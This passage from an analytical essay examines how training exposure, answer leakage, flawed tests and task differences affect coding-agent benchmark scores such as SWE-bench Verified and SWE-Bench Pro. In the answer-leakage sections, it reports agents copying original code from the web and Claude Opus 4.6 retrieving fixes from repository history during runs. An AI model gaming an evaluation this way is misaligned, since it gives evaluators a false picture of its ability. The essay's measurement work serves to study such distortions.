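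The `edit_only` task was one of 31 that GPT-5.2 solved although OpenAI considered them almost impossible. OpenAI had examined 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six experienced engineers reviewing each. It found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required a particular implementation. One test for the code checker Pylint imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out. The tests for one task from the mathematics library SymPy cover three bugs, only one of which is in the description.

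The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose because a strong model had trouble with them. The flawed tasks number 82, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If no agent could pass those 82 without having seen them before, the highest score possible without such exposure would be 83.6%. The best reported score at the time of the audit was 80.9%. Some agents may guess a required name correctly, so 83.6% isn't a strict limit, but near the top of the scale, a higher score may reflect more exposure rather than fewer errors. The same flaws also make an agent's error rate look worse than it is, because an agent that fails one of these tasks may still have written a good fix.

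### How many tasks can models recall?

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tried to measure how widespread recall is. Human experts divided each issue in SWE-bench Verified into pieces and arranged them from general to specific. The model first saw only the task's number and a few of the general pieces, with no access to the repository, the gold patch or the tests. The experts then revealed more pieces round by round, and after each round they checked the model's output against the gold patch for correct details that had not yet appeared in the prompt.

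The results fall into four levels: no valid recall, recall of a file or function, recall of the logic of the repair, and recall of actual patch code or test content. For every model tested, more than 65% of the tasks showed clear evidence of exposure, and more than 18% reached the level of patch or test content.

The lower figure is more convincing. A model reaches the weakest level of recall by naming an affected file or function, and the file-path test showed how often models can do that on newer issues. They might also work out the logic of a simple fix from a good description of the bug. Exact patch code is harder to guess, though still possible for a fix of one or two lines. Chen and colleagues do not report trying the procedure on tasks too new for the models to have seen, which would have shown how often the experts mistake a good guess for recall.

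### Answers found during the run

An agent may also find the solution on the web or in the project's version history while it is working. This is called answer leakage, and it can happen even if the model never saw the task in training. Testers can prevent leakage by cutting off the agent's access to the solution. If the model learned the solution in training, testers have to write new tasks because they cannot remove the solution from the model's weights.

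*GameLogicBench* (Che, Ge and colleagues, 2026) showed the effect of leakage by running the same agents with and without internet access. The benchmark contains 72 tasks in which an agent writes rules for games built with the Godot engine. In 23 of them, the agent works in an existing project, usually one derived from a public repository. In one such task, the testers emptied the functions in the code that moves a character, and the agent must rebuild them while the original code is still online.

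With the network open, four of the five combinations of model and harness fetched the original source code, and a manual check of transcripts showed that agents reused it directly. All four solved more of the 23 tasks than with the network sealed. Each model's weights were the same in both conditions, so exposure in training cannot explain the difference. The size of the effect is less certain, because each task is worth more than 4 percentage points and agents' results vary between attempts. Che and colleagues took all their official scores from sealed runs.

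Blocking network access doesn't help if the solution is in the files the agent receives. A copy of a repository may contain later commits, including the fix, so Tang and colleagues removed the version history from their tasks.

To look for copying, the SWE-bench team wrote a script that checks whether each patch in a submission contains every part of the gold patch verbatim, ignoring comments and any extra files the agent edited. In submissions for SWE-bench Verified, an average of 6.7% of patches matched, or about 34 of the 500, and no normal submission exceeded 13%. The team decided to question anyone whose rate was above 20%.

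One submission had a rate of 78.7%, but it contained 2,236 patches instead of 500. On the 500 that counted, the rate was 3.2%. The team concluded that someone had probably uploaded the wrong file, one that contained reference solutions.

The low match rates make wholesale copying unlikely, but they are weaker evidence against exposure, because a model trained on a fix can reproduce the idea in different code. Some matches must be coincidences, since two programmers who fix the same one-line bug will often write the same line. A match also doesn't show whether the agent reproduced the patch from training, found it or worked it out.

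Outside a benchmark, looking up an existing solution can be sensible. But it lowers the error rate only when a solution is available, so a score from runs with open internet access may not predict how well an agent will do on private work.

### Does exposure raise the score?

The step from "the model has seen this task" to "its score is too high" needs its own evidence. Suppose that a model has seen a share *e* of the tasks in a benchmark. With the help of memory it solves a share *a* of those tasks, and without memory it would have solved a share *b*. Exposure then adds

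$$e \times (a - b)$$

to its score. If it recalls 18% of the tasks and solves all of them, but would have solved only half without memory, its score is 9 points too high. If it would have solved 90% of them anyway, the excess is only 1.8 points.

Estimating *b* requires comparing a model's performance on the same tasks, or nearly the same tasks, with and without the help of memory. Comparing tasks the model recalls with tasks it doesn't recall would not reveal *b*, because simple, much-discussed bugs may be both easier to remember and easier to fix.

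Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Contamination Means Overestimation?*, tested how prior exposure to small programming exercises affects models' performance on them, and found that it often made no difference. They distinguished models that had seen only an exercise's input (such as a description of a function), only its output (the code), both separately, or both as a pair. They trained two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, from scratch with and without the test material. For the larger LLaMA and StarCoder, whose training data is public, they made unseen versions of examples from that data by changing the names in them.

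LLaMA and StarCoder scored significantly higher only after exposure to inputs paired with their outputs, not after exposure to the input alone, the output alone, or both separately. When the models wrote code from a description, exposure to pairs produced a relative gain of 5.62% to 21.82%. The largest of these gains was small in absolute terms, from 4.72 to 5.75 on a scale of 100.

GPT-2 also scored higher after exposure to pairs when Yang and colleagues tested it straight after pretraining. For example, it scored 34.83 on translating Java into C# with exposure and 21.03 without. But the advantage disappeared after they trained it further on up to 100,000 other examples of each exercise.

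If these results applied to current agents, much of the worry about public code would be misplaced. A model trained on Django's current source files would have seen the fixed code without the bug reports, so this training should not raise its SWE-bench score. Only text that pairs the report with the fix, such as a copy of the benchmark, would inflate the score.

These findings may not carry over, because the models are old, the exercises are short, and Yang and colleagues scored the output by its similarity to a reference text instead of running tests. Extensive further training may have erased GPT-2's memory of the pairs, but the patches that OpenAI extracted show that finished commercial models can still reproduce some solutions. GPT-5.2's use of `edit_only` also suggests that a stronger model can connect an issue with text from elsewhere in its training data. Still, Yang and colleagues'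 study shows that finding a task's code in a training set does not establish that the score is inflated.

Chen and colleagues tested current agents on disguised versions of the repositories in SWE-bench Verified. They rewrote the issue text, renamed the project's own files, classes and functions, reordered the definitions within files, and rewrote the code near the bug without changing its behavior. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite` everywhere. They kept the names of Python's built-in functions and of outside libraries. To limit the cost, they reordered and rewrote only code connected with the gold patch. They then checked that previously passing tests still passed on this code and that the bug was still there.

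| Model | Original | New names only | All four changes | Actions per task, original and changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% | 20 and 33 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% | 11 and 20 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% | 46 and 100 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | not tested | 42.3% | 51 and 92 |

The four changes together lowered the resolve rate by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. Gemini's drop was the largest, but Chen and colleagues ran it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of exposure, so its result isn't comparable with the others.

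New names lowered scores more than any other single change. Rewriting the issue left both GPT models' scores unchanged and lowered DeepSeek's by 2 points. It should have hurt more if the agents had mainly been recognising tasks by their wording. The names are used across the project, so much of the drop from changing them may reflect lost familiarity with the project rather than with the specific task. The experiment can't fully separate the two, since new names also make a remembered patch harder to apply.

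Disguising a repository might also make it harder for anyone to understand. Even a newcomer can guess from the name `QuerySet` that the class involves database queries, but not from `LedgerSuite`. To check this, Chen and colleagues applied the same changes to 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model resolved 17.27% of the tasks both with and without the changes. It took only 8% more actions on the changed versions, compared with 76% more on SWE-bench Verified.

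This supports their view that the drop comes from lost familiarity, but the check was small and used only one model. The agent solved 19 tasks (17.27%). If its rate had fallen in the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified, it would have solved 14 or 15, and chance alone could account for a difference of that size.

For the two models whose actions Chen and colleagues analysed in detail, more than 80% of the extra actions in the disguised repositories went into navigating, searching, reading and trying out code, rather than editing or testing it. In one Django task, an agent took 37 actions in the original repository, where it searched for the method named in the issue and found the right file at once. It took 217 actions to produce the same patch in the disguised version.

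DeepSeek-v4-Flash, which explored the most, also lost the fewest points of the three models that ran on all 500 tasks. When the same researchers had agents answer questions about three other disguised projects, its score barely changed (72.97 to 72.42), while GPT-5.4-mini, which explored much less, fell from 70.35 to 65.71. Other differences between the models could explain this pattern, since there were only a few of them. But we would expect the same pattern if an agent can make up for an unfamiliar project by reading more of it, and it suggests that a tight limit on time or actions will lower an agent's score more in a private codebase than in a famous one.

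## Scores on private and newly written code compared with public benchmarks

Researchers can disguise a public repository, which keeps the task the same but removes its familiar look. They can also compare a model's score on public tasks with its score on tasks that were unpublished when the model was trained. Unpublished tasks from a real company are closer to a reviewer's own work than a disguised version of Django is. But they differ from the public tasks, so they may be harder or easier for reasons unrelated to training data.

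### Measuring the gap

For one model, the public-private gap is

$$G = s_{\text{public}} - s_{\text{private}},$$

where each *s* is the share of tasks solved, with the same harness and the same limits on time and cost. A model that resolves 60% of the public tasks and 50% of the private ones has a gap of 10 points. The more alike the two sets are in everything except familiarity, the better the gap is as evidence.

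Researchers can make new and public tasks more comparable with a matched control, a set of new tasks chosen to be as hard as the public ones. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) built one for school mathematics, GSM1k, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. It contains more than 1,000 new word problems that match a popular public set, GSM8k, in features such as the number of solution steps and the share of people who can solve them. Some model families, including Phi and Mistral, scored clearly lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time scored about the same on both sets.

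The alternative is to sort tasks by date. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collects programming-contest problems with their publication dates, which lets researchers compare a model's scores on problems from before and after its training cutoff. One DeepSeek model did much worse on problems that the website LeetCode published after about September 2023. Exposure to earlier problems during training should make each model's score fall at its own cutoff, whereas an increase in difficulty should lower every model's score from the same month.

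Comparisons between benchmarks can mislead when their tasks are not matched for difficulty. Morph, a company that sells tools for coding agents, lists the scores that developers report on SWE-bench Verified and the newer SWE-Bench Pro. Claude Fable 5 falls from 95.0% to 80.0%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 80.6% to 54.2%. We would expect a large drop even from a model that had seen none of the tasks, because reference solutions change 11 lines on average in SWE-bench Verified and 107 in SWE-Bench Pro. Morph nevertheless treats the drop as a measure of how much SWE-bench Verified overstates ability.

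### SWE-Bench Pro at its launch

The best-known comparison of public with private code is in *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built for the data company Scale AI with 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories. Of these tasks, 731 are public and come from 11 open-source projects. Another 276 are private and come from 18 repositories that Scale bought from startups. The remaining 858 come from 12 other open-source projects and form a held-out set that Scale has not released.

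The open-source projects all use copyleft licences such as the GPL, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to release its source code. Deng and colleagues reasoned that AI companies would avoid training on such code for legal reasons. That makes exposure less likely but doesn't rule it out, and OpenAI's memory test found some weak cases of recall. Models may therefore be less familiar with the code on both sides of the comparison than with Django.

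Each task starts from a real code change, such as a bug fix or a new feature. Deng and colleagues excluded changes of fewer than 10 lines. To make the tasks clear, people rewrote each issue and added a list of requirements. They also gave the exact names of new functions where the tests needed them. In one task, the agent must add Google Books as a source of book data to Open library, the Internet Archive's catalogue. The requirements include the exact form of a web address, which the agent could not have guessed.

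All the models did worse on the private tasks than on the public ones. The table shows scores from runs that used the SWE-agent harness with a limit of 50 turns (a turn is one reply from the model, usually with a tool call). The public runs also had a cost limit of $2 per task. The last column gives a 95% interval for the gap.

| Model | Public | Private | Gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
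| GPT-5, high effort | 25.9% | 15.7% | 10.2 | 4.9 to 15.5 |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 23.3% | 14.9% | 8.4 | 3.2 to 13.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 | −0.5 to 10.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 9.1% | 8.5 | 4.1 to 12.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.5% | 10.1% | 3.4 | −0.9 to 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 4.9% | 3.6% | 1.3 | −1.4 to 4.0 |

The page Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* gives GPT-5's public score as 23.1% in one place and 23.3% in another, which hardly changes the result.

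The intervals come from the usual formula for the difference between two proportions. If a model solves a share *p* of *n* independent tasks, the variance of that share is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The variances of the two sets add up, so the interval is

$$G \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}.$$

GPT-5 at medium effort scored 0.233 on the 731 public tasks (*p*<sub>1</sub>) and 0.149 on the 276 private tasks (*p*<sub>2</sub>). The standard error of the difference is 0.0265, which gives a 95% margin of error of 5.2 points. About two thirds of the variance comes from the smaller private set. For Claude Opus 4.1, the interval for the difference includes zero, so these runs don't establish that it does worse on private code.

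### Why the intervals are too narrow

The formula assumes that an agent's results on different tasks are independent. But tasks from the same repository share a language, tests and conventions, so an agent that misunderstands any of these may fail many tasks. Deng and colleagues found that in some public repositories every model resolved less than 10% of the tasks, while in others some models resolved more than half. If Scale had happened to choose two or three easier projects, every model's public score would have been higher.

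A standard correction multiplies each variance by

$$1 + (m-1)\rho,$$

where *m* is the average number of tasks per repository and ρ is the correlation between the results of two tasks from the same repository. The public set has about 66 tasks per repository and the private set about 15. Nobody has published ρ for these runs. A value of 0.05 would mean that the true resolve rates of different repositories typically lie 8 or 9 points from the average, which seems modest beside the spread that Deng and colleagues report.

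With that value, the public variance grows by a factor of 4.3 and the private variance by a factor of 1.7. The interval for GPT-5 at medium effort widens from 3–14 points to 0–17, and the interval for Claude Opus 4.1 widens to between −4 and 14. To find out whether private code in general is harder for agents, researchers need more repositories, because testing more tasks from the same 29 would help only a little.

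All six models have gaps in the same direction, but this is weaker evidence than six independent results would be because they all attempted the same tasks. If the private tasks happened to be harder, that alone would have lowered all six models' scores on them.

### Gaps in 2026

Scale also keeps a leaderboard for the private tasks. Morph copied its scores in September 2026, but Morph has a product to sell, so the copy needs checking before anyone relies on it. The public scores in the copy do match those on Scale's own page.

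Many of the paired public and private scores in Morph's copy are not comparable. Claude Sonnet 4 is listed at 42.7% on the public tasks and 9.1% on the private ones, a difference of 33.6 points. The private score dates from the launch, when Deng and colleagues limited runs to 50 turns. The public score comes from a later run with 250 turns and no cost limit. Under the launch limits, the model scored 17.6% on the public tasks, so about 25 of the 33.6 points come from the looser limits and only 8.5 from the change of code.

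Other figures show how strongly the budget affects scores. GPT-5 at high effort resolved 25.9% of the public tasks under the launch limits and 36.3% in an early run with the larger budget, listed on Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* page. The current leaderboard has it at 41.8%. The model was equally familiar with the code each time, yet its score changed by more than any gap in the launch table.

Morph's copy lists four models that were run on both sets with the same harness, mini-swe-agent. The intervals below again treat the tasks as independent, so they are too narrow.

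| Model | Public | Private | Gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 | 9 to 23 |
| Muse Spark | 55.0% | 44.7% | 10.3 | 3 to 17 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 | 3 to 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 | −2 to 12 |

A reviewer will care more about failures than successes. GPT-5.4 failed 41% of the public tasks and 57% of the private ones, a rate 1.4 times as high. Claude Opus 4.6 failed 48% and 53%, a rate only 1.1 times as high. As models improve and fail less often, the same gap in percentage points is a larger relative increase. A gap of 10 points raises a failure rate of 80% by an eighth, but it would double a failure rate of 10%.

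All the models attempted the same tasks, but GPT-5.4 scored 7 points higher than Claude Opus 4.6 on the public set and 4 points lower on the private set. If the private tasks differed only in being harder, we would expect both models' scores to fall by roughly the same amount. GPT-5.4 may have been more familiar with the public projects than Claude Opus 4.6 was, or it may do worse with something else about the startups' code, such as its languages. The 11-point difference between the two gaps is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 21 points even before allowing for clustering.

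Answer leakage could distort these gaps too. Morph reports that the containers (the packaged environments in which agents work) held each project's full version history, including the fix. A user of mini-swe-agent found that Claude Opus 4.6 looked up the fix this way in 21 of 100 SWE-Bench Pro tasks. The maintainers closed that report in March 2026, but Scale hasn't said whether its runs used a corrected version. The leak would make an agent's gap look larger if only the public containers had the history, but smaller if the private ones had it too and the agent looked up fixes in both. Datacurve, which audited the benchmark, flagged Claude Opus 4.6 for this behaviour but not GPT-5.4, so the difference between their gaps may partly reflect what they looked up.

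### Progress on both sets

OpenAI reports that the best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The tasks were on the internet all that time, but Scale's runs suggest that newer models training on them is not the main reason for the improvement. Between the launch and September 2026, the best score in Scale's runs rose by about 36 points on the public tasks (from 25.9% to 61.5%) and about 34 points on the private ones (from 17.8% to 51.5%). Exposure to the public tasks can't explain the gain on private code. Larger budgets and a different harness probably contributed to both gains.

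Scale released a revised public set of 642 tasks in September 2026, but Scale Labs' list of leaderboards includes no private counterpart, so nobody outside Scale can calculate the gap between public and private scores for the newest models. The top three models on the revised set score between 99.1% and 99.4%, and between 92% and 98% on a subset of hard tasks. Two of the three, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1, have training cutoffs in May and June 2026, long after the original tasks became public.

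One of them, Claude Fable 5.1, does have a score on private code, from a much smaller test. *Introducing Real-SWE* (Specific Labs, 2026) used working code licensed from businesses for ten tasks, such as correcting bills and calculating taxes. Claude Fable 5.1 had the best result, 38.8%. It scored 99.1% on Scale's revised public set with the same harness, Claude Code.

Specific Labs chose work that often spans several services and depends on a company's own rules, so the 60-point gap is less alarming than it would be between comparable tasks. The test set also has only ten tasks, and repeating each one many times doesn't make them more representative. Still, the result shows that an agent can score near 100% on public tasks and often fail on private work.

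### Tasks newer than the training data

With private code, both the task and the project are new to the model. Recent issues from public projects allow a narrower comparison, because the fix can't have been in the model's training data, but much of the project may have been. SWE-rebench adds such issues each month. For its December 2025 tasks, it reported scores of 57.6% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview and 56.5% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

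Measuring a gap requires comparing those scores with scores on older tasks of the same difficulty. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) introduced a similar collection, SWE-bench-Live, and reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the OpenHands harness resolved 19.25% of its tasks, compared with 43.2% of the older tasks in SWE-bench Verified. However, people had screened the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, while an automated process built SWE-bench-Live, so the difference could reflect the quality of the tasks as well as their age.

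In *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025) used a file-naming test like that of Liang and colleagues to compare old and new issues. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified and three other sets of issues. One set had 500 issues from BeetleBox, an older collection, and covered five popular Python projects, including Ansible and LangChain. The other two were SWE-rebench's issues for January 2025 (109) and September 2025 (50), both later than November 2024, the date they give as the models' cutoff.

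The models received either the issue alone or the issue with a list of the project's files, but never the code. Prathifkumar and colleagues counted how often the answer included every file that the human fix changed, and how often it included at least one. The table gives the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the other model's results were similar.

| Issues | Issue only: all files | Issue only: at least one | With file list: all files | With file list: at least one |
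|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 63% | 71% | 73% | 82% |
| BeetleBox | 12% | 45% | 18% | 60% |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 | 19% | 39% | 44% | 82% |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 | 8% | 30% | 22% | 70% |

The abstract reports that models "performed 3 times better" on SWE-bench Verified and were six times better at finding edited files. Both figures are for naming files from the issue alone, one compared with SWE-rebench and the other with BeetleBox. The models didn't write fixes in this study, so it doesn't show that they are three times better at resolving issues on SWE-bench Verified.

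Prathifkumar and colleagues argue that the models had probably seen the benchmark's tasks, because models that simply knew popular Python projects well should have done almost as well on Ansible or LangChain. The argument is reasonable, but the largest differences depend on requiring the model to name every changed file. On BeetleBox, the model named at least one correct file for 45% of the issues but every correct file for only 12%, so many of those fixes must involve several files. Fixes in SWE-bench Verified change about one file on average, which makes a complete answer much easier.

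When naming one correct file is enough to count as a success, the advantage over BeetleBox falls from a factor of five to 1.6. The file list also matters. With it, Claude 3.7 Sonnet named a correct file for 82% of the issues from January 2025, the same rate as on SWE-bench Verified. It did worse on the September issues, but there were only 50, so that score is uncertain by about 13 points in either direction.

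An agent can normally get the file list by looking through the repository, so it may have little trouble finding where to start on an issue it has never seen. Finding every file that needs to change is harder, and a reviewer can easily miss an incomplete fix because the edited lines may all be correct.

The tasks in DeepSWE, a benchmark from Datacurve, have no published solutions. Epoch AI describes it as 113 tasks in 91 active open-source repositories, written from scratch and never submitted to the projects. Agents work without internet access, and a separate hand-written program checks what the finished code does without requiring a particular implementation. A model may have been trained on code from these projects, but it is unlikely to have been trained on the tasks. Measuring the gap between a model's scores on new and published tasks would also require published tasks of equal difficulty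 from the same projects.

### Harder tasks and different languages

The private tasks in SWE-Bench Pro may be harder than the public ones for anyone. Deng and colleagues found that resolve rates on the public set fell sharply as the number of changed files rose. They report an average solution size of 107.4 lines in 4.1 files, but give no separate figure for the private tasks. They also haven't published how long a human engineer would need for the tasks in each set, which would be a more direct way to match the two sets by difficulty.

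Differences in the mix of programming languages could also create a gap between public and private scores. On the public tasks, models generally did better in Go and Python than in JavaScript and TypeScript. Suppose an agent resolves 30% of tasks in the first two languages and 15% in the others, whether the code is public or private. If half of the public tasks and a quarter of the private ones are in Go or Python, it will score 22.5% on the public set and 18.75% on the private one. The language mix alone would cause this gap of almost 4 points. Deng and colleagues analyzed results by language only for the public set, to avoid revealing the private code, so outsiders can't correct for this.

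If a model does worse in a language because it saw less of that language in training, it lacks component familiarity and would also score lower on public repositories in that language. A company that already writes ordinary Python would gain nothing by avoiding the less familiar language.

Established open-source projects usually need documentation that outside contributors can follow, while a startup with six engineers can keep much of its knowledge in conversation. Deng and colleagues suggest that documentation quality helps explain why results vary between repositories, but they didn't measure it. Poor documentation matters more when the model learned little about the project in training, so its effect is hard to separate from that of novelty, even in principle.

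### Missing requirements and broken tests

A task's description can greatly affect scores even when the code is equally familiar. When Deng and colleagues removed the added requirements and function names from the public tasks, leaving only the rewritten issue, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%. Many of the additional failures were probably acceptable solutions that used a different function name from the one in the tests.

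These drops, of 17.5 and 14.5 points, are larger than either model's gap at launch. Like the public tasks, the private ones come with additional information, but nobody outside Scale can check whether it is as complete. If the people who wrote the requirements knew the open-source projects better, or had longer public discussions to work from, the private descriptions might lack details needed to pass the tests. Even a small shortfall could account for several points of the difference.

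The tests are another source of error. In 2026 OpenAI audited the benchmark's 731 public tasks, using an automated filter that flagged 286 as suspicious. AI agents investigated each flagged task in its own repository before a researcher made the final decision, and this review judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task independently, and they judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its earlier advice to use the benchmark.

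The faults it found can raise or lower scores. Some tests require details that the description doesn't mention, and some descriptions contradict the tests. For example, Morph describes a report that the instructions for one task in the music server Navidrome are to return no value where the test expects "1", so an agent that follows them fails. Other tests check too little, so an incomplete fix passes. The engineers found this to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

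To see how faulty tests affect the gap, suppose that an agent can't pass a share *u* of the tasks in a set, because their tests reject good solutions, and that it solves a share *a* of the rest. Its score is then *a*(1 − *u*). If *a* is the same for public and private code,

$$G = a\,(u_{\text{private}} - u_{\text{public}}).$$

If *a* is 80%, and 30% of the public tasks and 40% of the private ones are impossible, the scores would be 56% and 48%. The 8-point gap would come entirely from the tests. But if both sets had the same share of impossible tasks, the impossible tasks would hide part of any real difference. At 30%, a 10-point difference on the solvable tasks would appear as 7 points.

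OpenAI's audit gives no figures for the private tasks, so we don't know which of these cases is closer to the truth. Models can also pass some of the broken tasks. If 30% of the public set is broken, a score of 80.3% includes at least 10 points from broken tasks. Some of those points may come from tests that check too little, and others from lucky guesses, exposure or answer leakage.

Broken tasks also matter more as agents improve, because they make up a growing share of the remaining failures. Terminal-Bench reports that when reviewers examined the hardest tasks from more than 30 benchmarks, they rejected about a third as broken. For example, one SWE-Bench Pro task required log messages in a format that the instructions did not specify. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that leaderboards should publish their audits and a second score for any cleaner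 subset of tasks. This would help in interpreting the gap between public and private scores only if Scale audited the private tasks to the same standard as the public ones.

### How much of the gap comes from novelty

Nobody can yet reliably say how much of the gap between public and private scores comes from novelty. For the four models with comparable runs in 2026, the gap ranges from about 5 to 16 points. The invented differences in language and test quality above would together produce about 12 points, more than the whole gap for every model except GPT-5.4. Novelty could also account for the whole gap, or for more than that if the private tasks happened to be easier. When Chen and colleagues disguised the repositories in SWE-bench Verified, resolve rates fell by 6 to 14 points. That drop is similar in size to the gap, so novelty could plausibly play a large role, but the tasks and models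 were different.

No existing comparison isolates novelty, because each pair of task sets differs in too many other ways. The available sets do differ in which kinds of familiarity they remove:

| Tasks | Could the model have seen the solution? | Could it know the project? |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro, public | yes | yes |
| SWE-Bench Pro, held-out | yes, in the project's public history | yes |
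| SWE-rebench, months after the cutoff | no | yes |
| DeepSWE | unlikely | yes |
| SWE-Bench Pro, private | unlikely | unlikely |

If these sets were equally difficult and well made, comparing their scores would separate the effects of the different kinds of familiarity. A lower score on the held-out tasks than on the public ones would suggest that models had benefited from the benchmark's publication. A lower score on the private tasks than on DeepSWE would suggest that they had benefited from familiarity with the projects. Scale could make part of this comparison because it built the public, held-out and private sets by the same process, but its public leaderboards omit the held-out results.

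A convincing study would also need many more private repositories, a check on how long the tasks in both sets take engineers who are new to the code, and the same audit of the tests for both. The result would still be an average over repositories, which a company could use to decide how far to discount a public score before relying on an agent. It wouldn't help a reviewer choose which of this week's changes to read first, because every task in a private codebase is equally private. The reviewer would need to know how tasks within the same project differ in their familiarity to the agent.

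## Experiments that hold the problem fixed and change how familiar it is

Public and private tasks differ in more than familiarity, so a lower score on private tasks has several possible explanations. Researchers can rule out most of these by giving a model the same problem in a familiar form and an unfamiliar one, for example by disguising a public repository. The main risk is that the unfamiliar form makes the problem harder even for someone who knows that form well.

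### Changing one rule

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) took 11 tasks that language models did well and changed one of the usual rules in each. For example, they had models add numbers in base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8. The sum 27 + 62 is 89 in base 10 but 100 in base 9. In base 9, 7 + 2 makes nine, so one writes 0 and carries 1, and the next column, 2 + 6 + 1, makes nine again. Other tests used "ThonPy", an invented version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0, and chess openings in which the knights and bishops had swapped places.

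Wu and colleagues describe a task as a function $f_w(x)$, where *x* is the input and *w* is the rules in force. Most benchmarks vary only *x*, but these tests vary *w*. Carrying works the same way in base 9 as in base 10, so a model that has learned a general procedure for addition should be about as accurate in both, while a model whose procedure is tied to base 10 should do worse in base 9.

A model could also fail because it misread or ignored the new rule. To check for this, Wu and colleagues asked much easier questions under the same rule, such as which number comes after 18 in base 9 (the answer is 20). A model that answers these correctly has understood the instruction, so its addition errors must come from applying the rule.

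GPT-4 and three other models of the time did better than chance on most of the changed tasks, but consistently worse than on the ordinary versions. Wu and colleagues concluded that the models had some general skill but also relied on procedures that worked only under the usual rules.

The models already knew all of the new rules. MATLAB and R number lists from 1, and programmers often use bases 8 and 16. The tests therefore measure whether models follow a habit from training instead of a clear instruction when the two conflict, which is narrower than novelty. The private scheduler's empty string for a missing owner poses the same problem.

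Newer models still show this weakness, but mainly when a task takes several steps. The 2026 study *The Table Says Otherwise* gave models tables of data, changed some values so that they contradicted well-known facts, and asked the same questions about both versions. When the answer was in a single cell, GPT-5.4-Mini did equally well on both. When it had to combine several pieces of the table, its accuracy was 10 points lower on the altered version, and on the longest chains of reasoning it fell from 77% to 58%. The questions were no harder with the new values, so the drop is good evidence that at some step the model used facts it remembered instead of the values in the table.

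In all these tests, the model receives the changed rule or value directly. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) points out that Wu and colleagues' models never had to infer anything hidden. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4o scored 93.1% when it only had to apply a stated change, and 68.6% when it first had to work out an unstated value from the outcome. The second kind of problem has an extra step, so the difference doesn't measure unfamiliarity. But these problems are closer to what an agent faces in a private project, where the unusual rule may be undocumented.

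### The same 80 problems in rare languages

A larger change is to keep the problem and replace the programming language. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tests models on 80 short problems in five esoteric languages, which people invented as jokes or experiments. The problems form four tiers of 20. The easiest tier includes adding two integers and reversing a string, and the hardest includes finding the longest rising sequence in a list of numbers.

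| Language | What a program consists of | GitHub repositories | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | eight symbols that change a row of memory cells | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | spaces, tabs and line breaks only | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | a grid of characters, read in four directions | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | functions applied to functions, with no variables | 25 | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | a play whose dialogue does the calculation | 11 | 2.5% |

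The repository counts are too low because they rely on labels that repository owners choose to add, but every language is counted the same way. By this count, Python has about 340 times as many repositories as Brainfuck and over 60,000 times as many as Shakespeare.

The five models were GPT-5.4, o4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2.5. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80 problems in Python, and Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2.5 solved 79 each. Scores in JavaScript were the same. The best result in the esoteric languages was 9 problems out of 80, in Befunge-98, so GPT-5.4 failed at least 71 problems in that language that it had solved in Python. No model solved any of the 60 problems above the easiest tier in any of the five esoteric languages.

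A small example shows what the models had to do. This Python program reads two digits, such as `34`, and prints their sum:

```
a, b = input()
print(int(a) + int(b))
```

In Brainfuck the same program is:

```
,>,[<+>-]++++++[<-------->-]<.
```

A comma reads one character into the current memory cell as a number, and the arrows move between cells. The code in the first pair of brackets repeats until the second cell holds 0, each time moving 1 from it to the first cell. The computer stores "3" as 51 and "4" as 52, so the total is 103. The rest of the program subtracts 8 six times, which leaves 55, the code for "7". The full stop then prints the "7".

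This version works only if the sum is a single digit. The benchmark's addition problem includes negative numbers and sums such as 1000. A Brainfuck cell can't hold a value above 255, so a correct program has to store each digit in its own cell and carry between them.

### Hints, examples and feedback

Every prompt included documentation for the language. One of the researchers had written solutions to most of the problems using only that documentation and an interpreter (the program that runs the code), so the models had enough information in principle. Sharma and Chopra tried five ways of prompting:

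- the documentation and the problem alone
- the same with three solved examples
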